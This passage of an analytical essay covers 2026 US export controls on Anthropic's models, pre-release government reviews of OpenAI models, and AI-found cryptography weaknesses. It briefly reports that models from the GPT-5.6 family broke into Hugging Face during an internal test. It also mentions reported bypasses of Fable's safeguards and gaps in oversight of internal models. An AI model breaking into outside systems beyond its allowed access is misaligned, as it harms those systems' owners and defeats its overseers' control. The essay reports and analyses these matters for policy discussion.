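On June 26, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick sent another that let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said the approved users were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had stronger safeguards. Officials apparently found it easier to trust a short list of users than the safeguards on a product for everyone.

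On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added cybersecurity safeguards during weeks of discussions. These may have fixed a real weakness, or they may have been a concession to end the dispute. The public can't tell which, because the government hasn't published its evidence.

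### Did Anthropic's warnings bring this on?

After the order, Yann LeCun accused Amodei of "ridiculous fearmongering" and said Amodei was reaping what he had sown. The Financial Times counted words in the two companies' statements, articles and social media posts that year, including those by their CEOs, to look for a pattern. Digital Today relayed the results.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
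| Terms about risk, regulation and safety per 1,000 words | 5 | 0.6 |
| Uses of "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| Uses of "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |
| Uses of "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |

Anthropic talked about danger roughly eight times as often for the same amount of text. But a word count can't separate warnings from reassurances, so a company could score high by telling the public not to worry. Anthropic's June 12 statement, for example, uses "safeguard" or "safeguards" seven times, mostly to argue that Fable was safe.

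OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. If alarming language had caused the restrictions, as LeCun's explanation holds, OpenAI should have avoided them. Officials were evidently worried about what both companies' models could do. Anthropic's language may have made them more nervous, but it can't be the whole explanation.

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but ordered Anthropic to cut off existing users. GPT-5.6 wasn't public yet, so a request to delay it was enough. Just Security noted that the different treatment led some people to suspect retaliation for Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. A week before the order, the administration had also told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, which some experts read as a response to the same fight.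 But if the government had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, it probably wouldn't have lifted the order after 18 days, while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

Several other explanations are circulating. Froman mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of Mythos with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* relays a Semafor report that officials worried that a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic says the administration didn't mention that when they discussed the export controls.

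The order fits a worry about foreign access better than a worry about safeguards. It applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could exploit a weakness in Fable's safeguards just as well. But this isn't strong evidence of the real motive. Officials had no AI law and may have used export law, which is about foreigners, because it was the closest law that let them act quickly.

Sacks, by then the former AI czar, gave the government's side, saying that trusted partners had reported ways around the safeguards, that Anthropic had played them down, and that officials had imposed the ban reluctantly. If he is right, officials believed Anthropic when it said its models were dangerous but doubted it when it said this problem was minor. That was reasonable, since Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping Fable on sale. But that interest was a reason to test the company's reassurance,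 and officials could have done so with little effort.

EFF goes too far in arguing that the government overreacted to hype. It says that other companies were already closing the gap and that nothing about Mythos was dangerous enough to justify exceptional export controls. But AISI had confirmed in April that Mythos was a real advance, and Anthropic itself expected people eventually to find ways around every model's safeguards, so a report of a bypass deserved urgent attention.

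On the public evidence, officials were right to pay attention, but their response was too large. The order cut off a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people used, because of a demonstration that officials seem not to have compared with what other models could do. It also interrupted the work of people using the models for defense. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. If officials had secret evidence that Chinese hackers were using the model, cutting off foreign access would look much more reasonable, although an order aimed at the suspected users would still have done less damage.

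The order probably cost Anthropic little directly. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* reports that the new models were expensive to run and that the company was subsidizing them for the first two weeks. The larger risk was to the industry's reputation abroad. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that "you can't rely on something that could be switched off", and foreign customers who agree may choose Chinese open models, which no government can switch off remotely. The order was meant to protect American security, but it could therefore help Chinese AI companies.

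### Reviews before release

The government's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was calmer and shorter than Anthropic's suspension, and it didn't take a working product away from anyone. OpenAI showed the models to the government before launch, released them only to selected partners on June 26, and released them to everyone on July 9 after officials approved. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe them. He thought government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

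But the review left a serious gap because it started when a company wanted to sell a model. It did nothing about the risk from models that the company was still testing or using internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face, one of them from the GPT-5.6 family, did so during a test inside OpenAI.

By August the White House was working with the companies on further safety measures that it kept secret, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Lawmakers complained that the administration's strategy was "ad-hoc".

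OpenAI then submitted Astra for review before its September launch. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had put in its own "critical" category for hacking ability. Under the administration's framework, officials can access a model for up to 30 days before release. The process is voluntary, though Altman said, "we of course did it". Few companies would want to risk refusing after what happened to Anthropic in June.

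The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. Secrecy can keep attackers from learning what officials look for, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. Smaller companies don't know what they would have to do to pass, and the public can't check whether OpenAI got an easier test than Anthropic would have.

### The cryptography findings

Officials handled a stranger set of claims better at the end of 2026. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results that an internal Claude model found. Lattice cryptography protects data with geometric problems in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect quantum computers to break older methods. One paper described a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

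A panel of cryptographers checked the attack and reported in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that it doesn't break the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to those standards. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

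The experts could work this quickly because Anthropic had published the mathematics with proofs that a computer can check, so they didn't have to decide how far to trust the company. Anyone who dismissed the announcement as marketing would have missed a real attack, but panic might have led people to abandon standards that still work.

The next claim was much harder for outsiders to check. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that they had told the US government first.

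The government was already acting on the discovery when the two companies announced it. On December 2 the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Neither agency sells AI, though their judgments may not be fully independent because the Americans had briefed the British. Without the agencies' responses, a skeptic might have suspected an advertisement, since the companies claimed an extraordinary ability and offered no proof.

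Both companies also moved up their own switch to the newer standards, to the first half of 2027. The switch would waste a lot of engineering work if the weaknesses weren't real, so moving it up is some evidence that the companies believed their own announcement.

People without access to the details found it harder to judge how serious the weaknesses were. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause in their statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

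Better habits partly explain the contrast with June. The companies told officials privately, and officials responded by urging networks to replace the weak cryptography. But verifying a mathematical attack is also easier than measuring how much a safeguard reduces the risk from a chatbot. An expert can check whether the attack works, while a safeguard that withstands a thousand attempts to bypass it may fail on the next one.

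### What governments can test and what they take on trust

Governments now have real capacity to test models, as AISI's work on Mythos showed. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 that give it access to their major new models before release. Before Fable's launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards. None found a method that worked broadly. That result was reported by Anthropic, and another company reported a narrower bypass soon after the launch.

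Early access depends on government permission, and Chatham House notes that restrictions on foreign access also affect foreign safety institutes. The June order therefore threatened to shut out AISI's experts just as American officials needed to know how dangerous the models were. An exemption for allied testers would have preserved a source of evidence independent of Anthropic.

Officials still rely on the companies for much other information. They may not know which models a company has built but not released, what those models are doing inside the company, or which internal test results it has withheld. They also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers get. The version of Llama 4 tested on LMArena was not. The Pentagon also has contracts that ask the companies themselves for forecasts.

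Officials could reduce this dependence without building their own frontier models. Congress could require companies to tell testers when they begin using a much stronger model internally, and inspectors could check those reports against records of computing use. The voluntary reviews don't guarantee such access. Before Astra's launch, Altman told Axios that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon, and asked people to "take our word for it".
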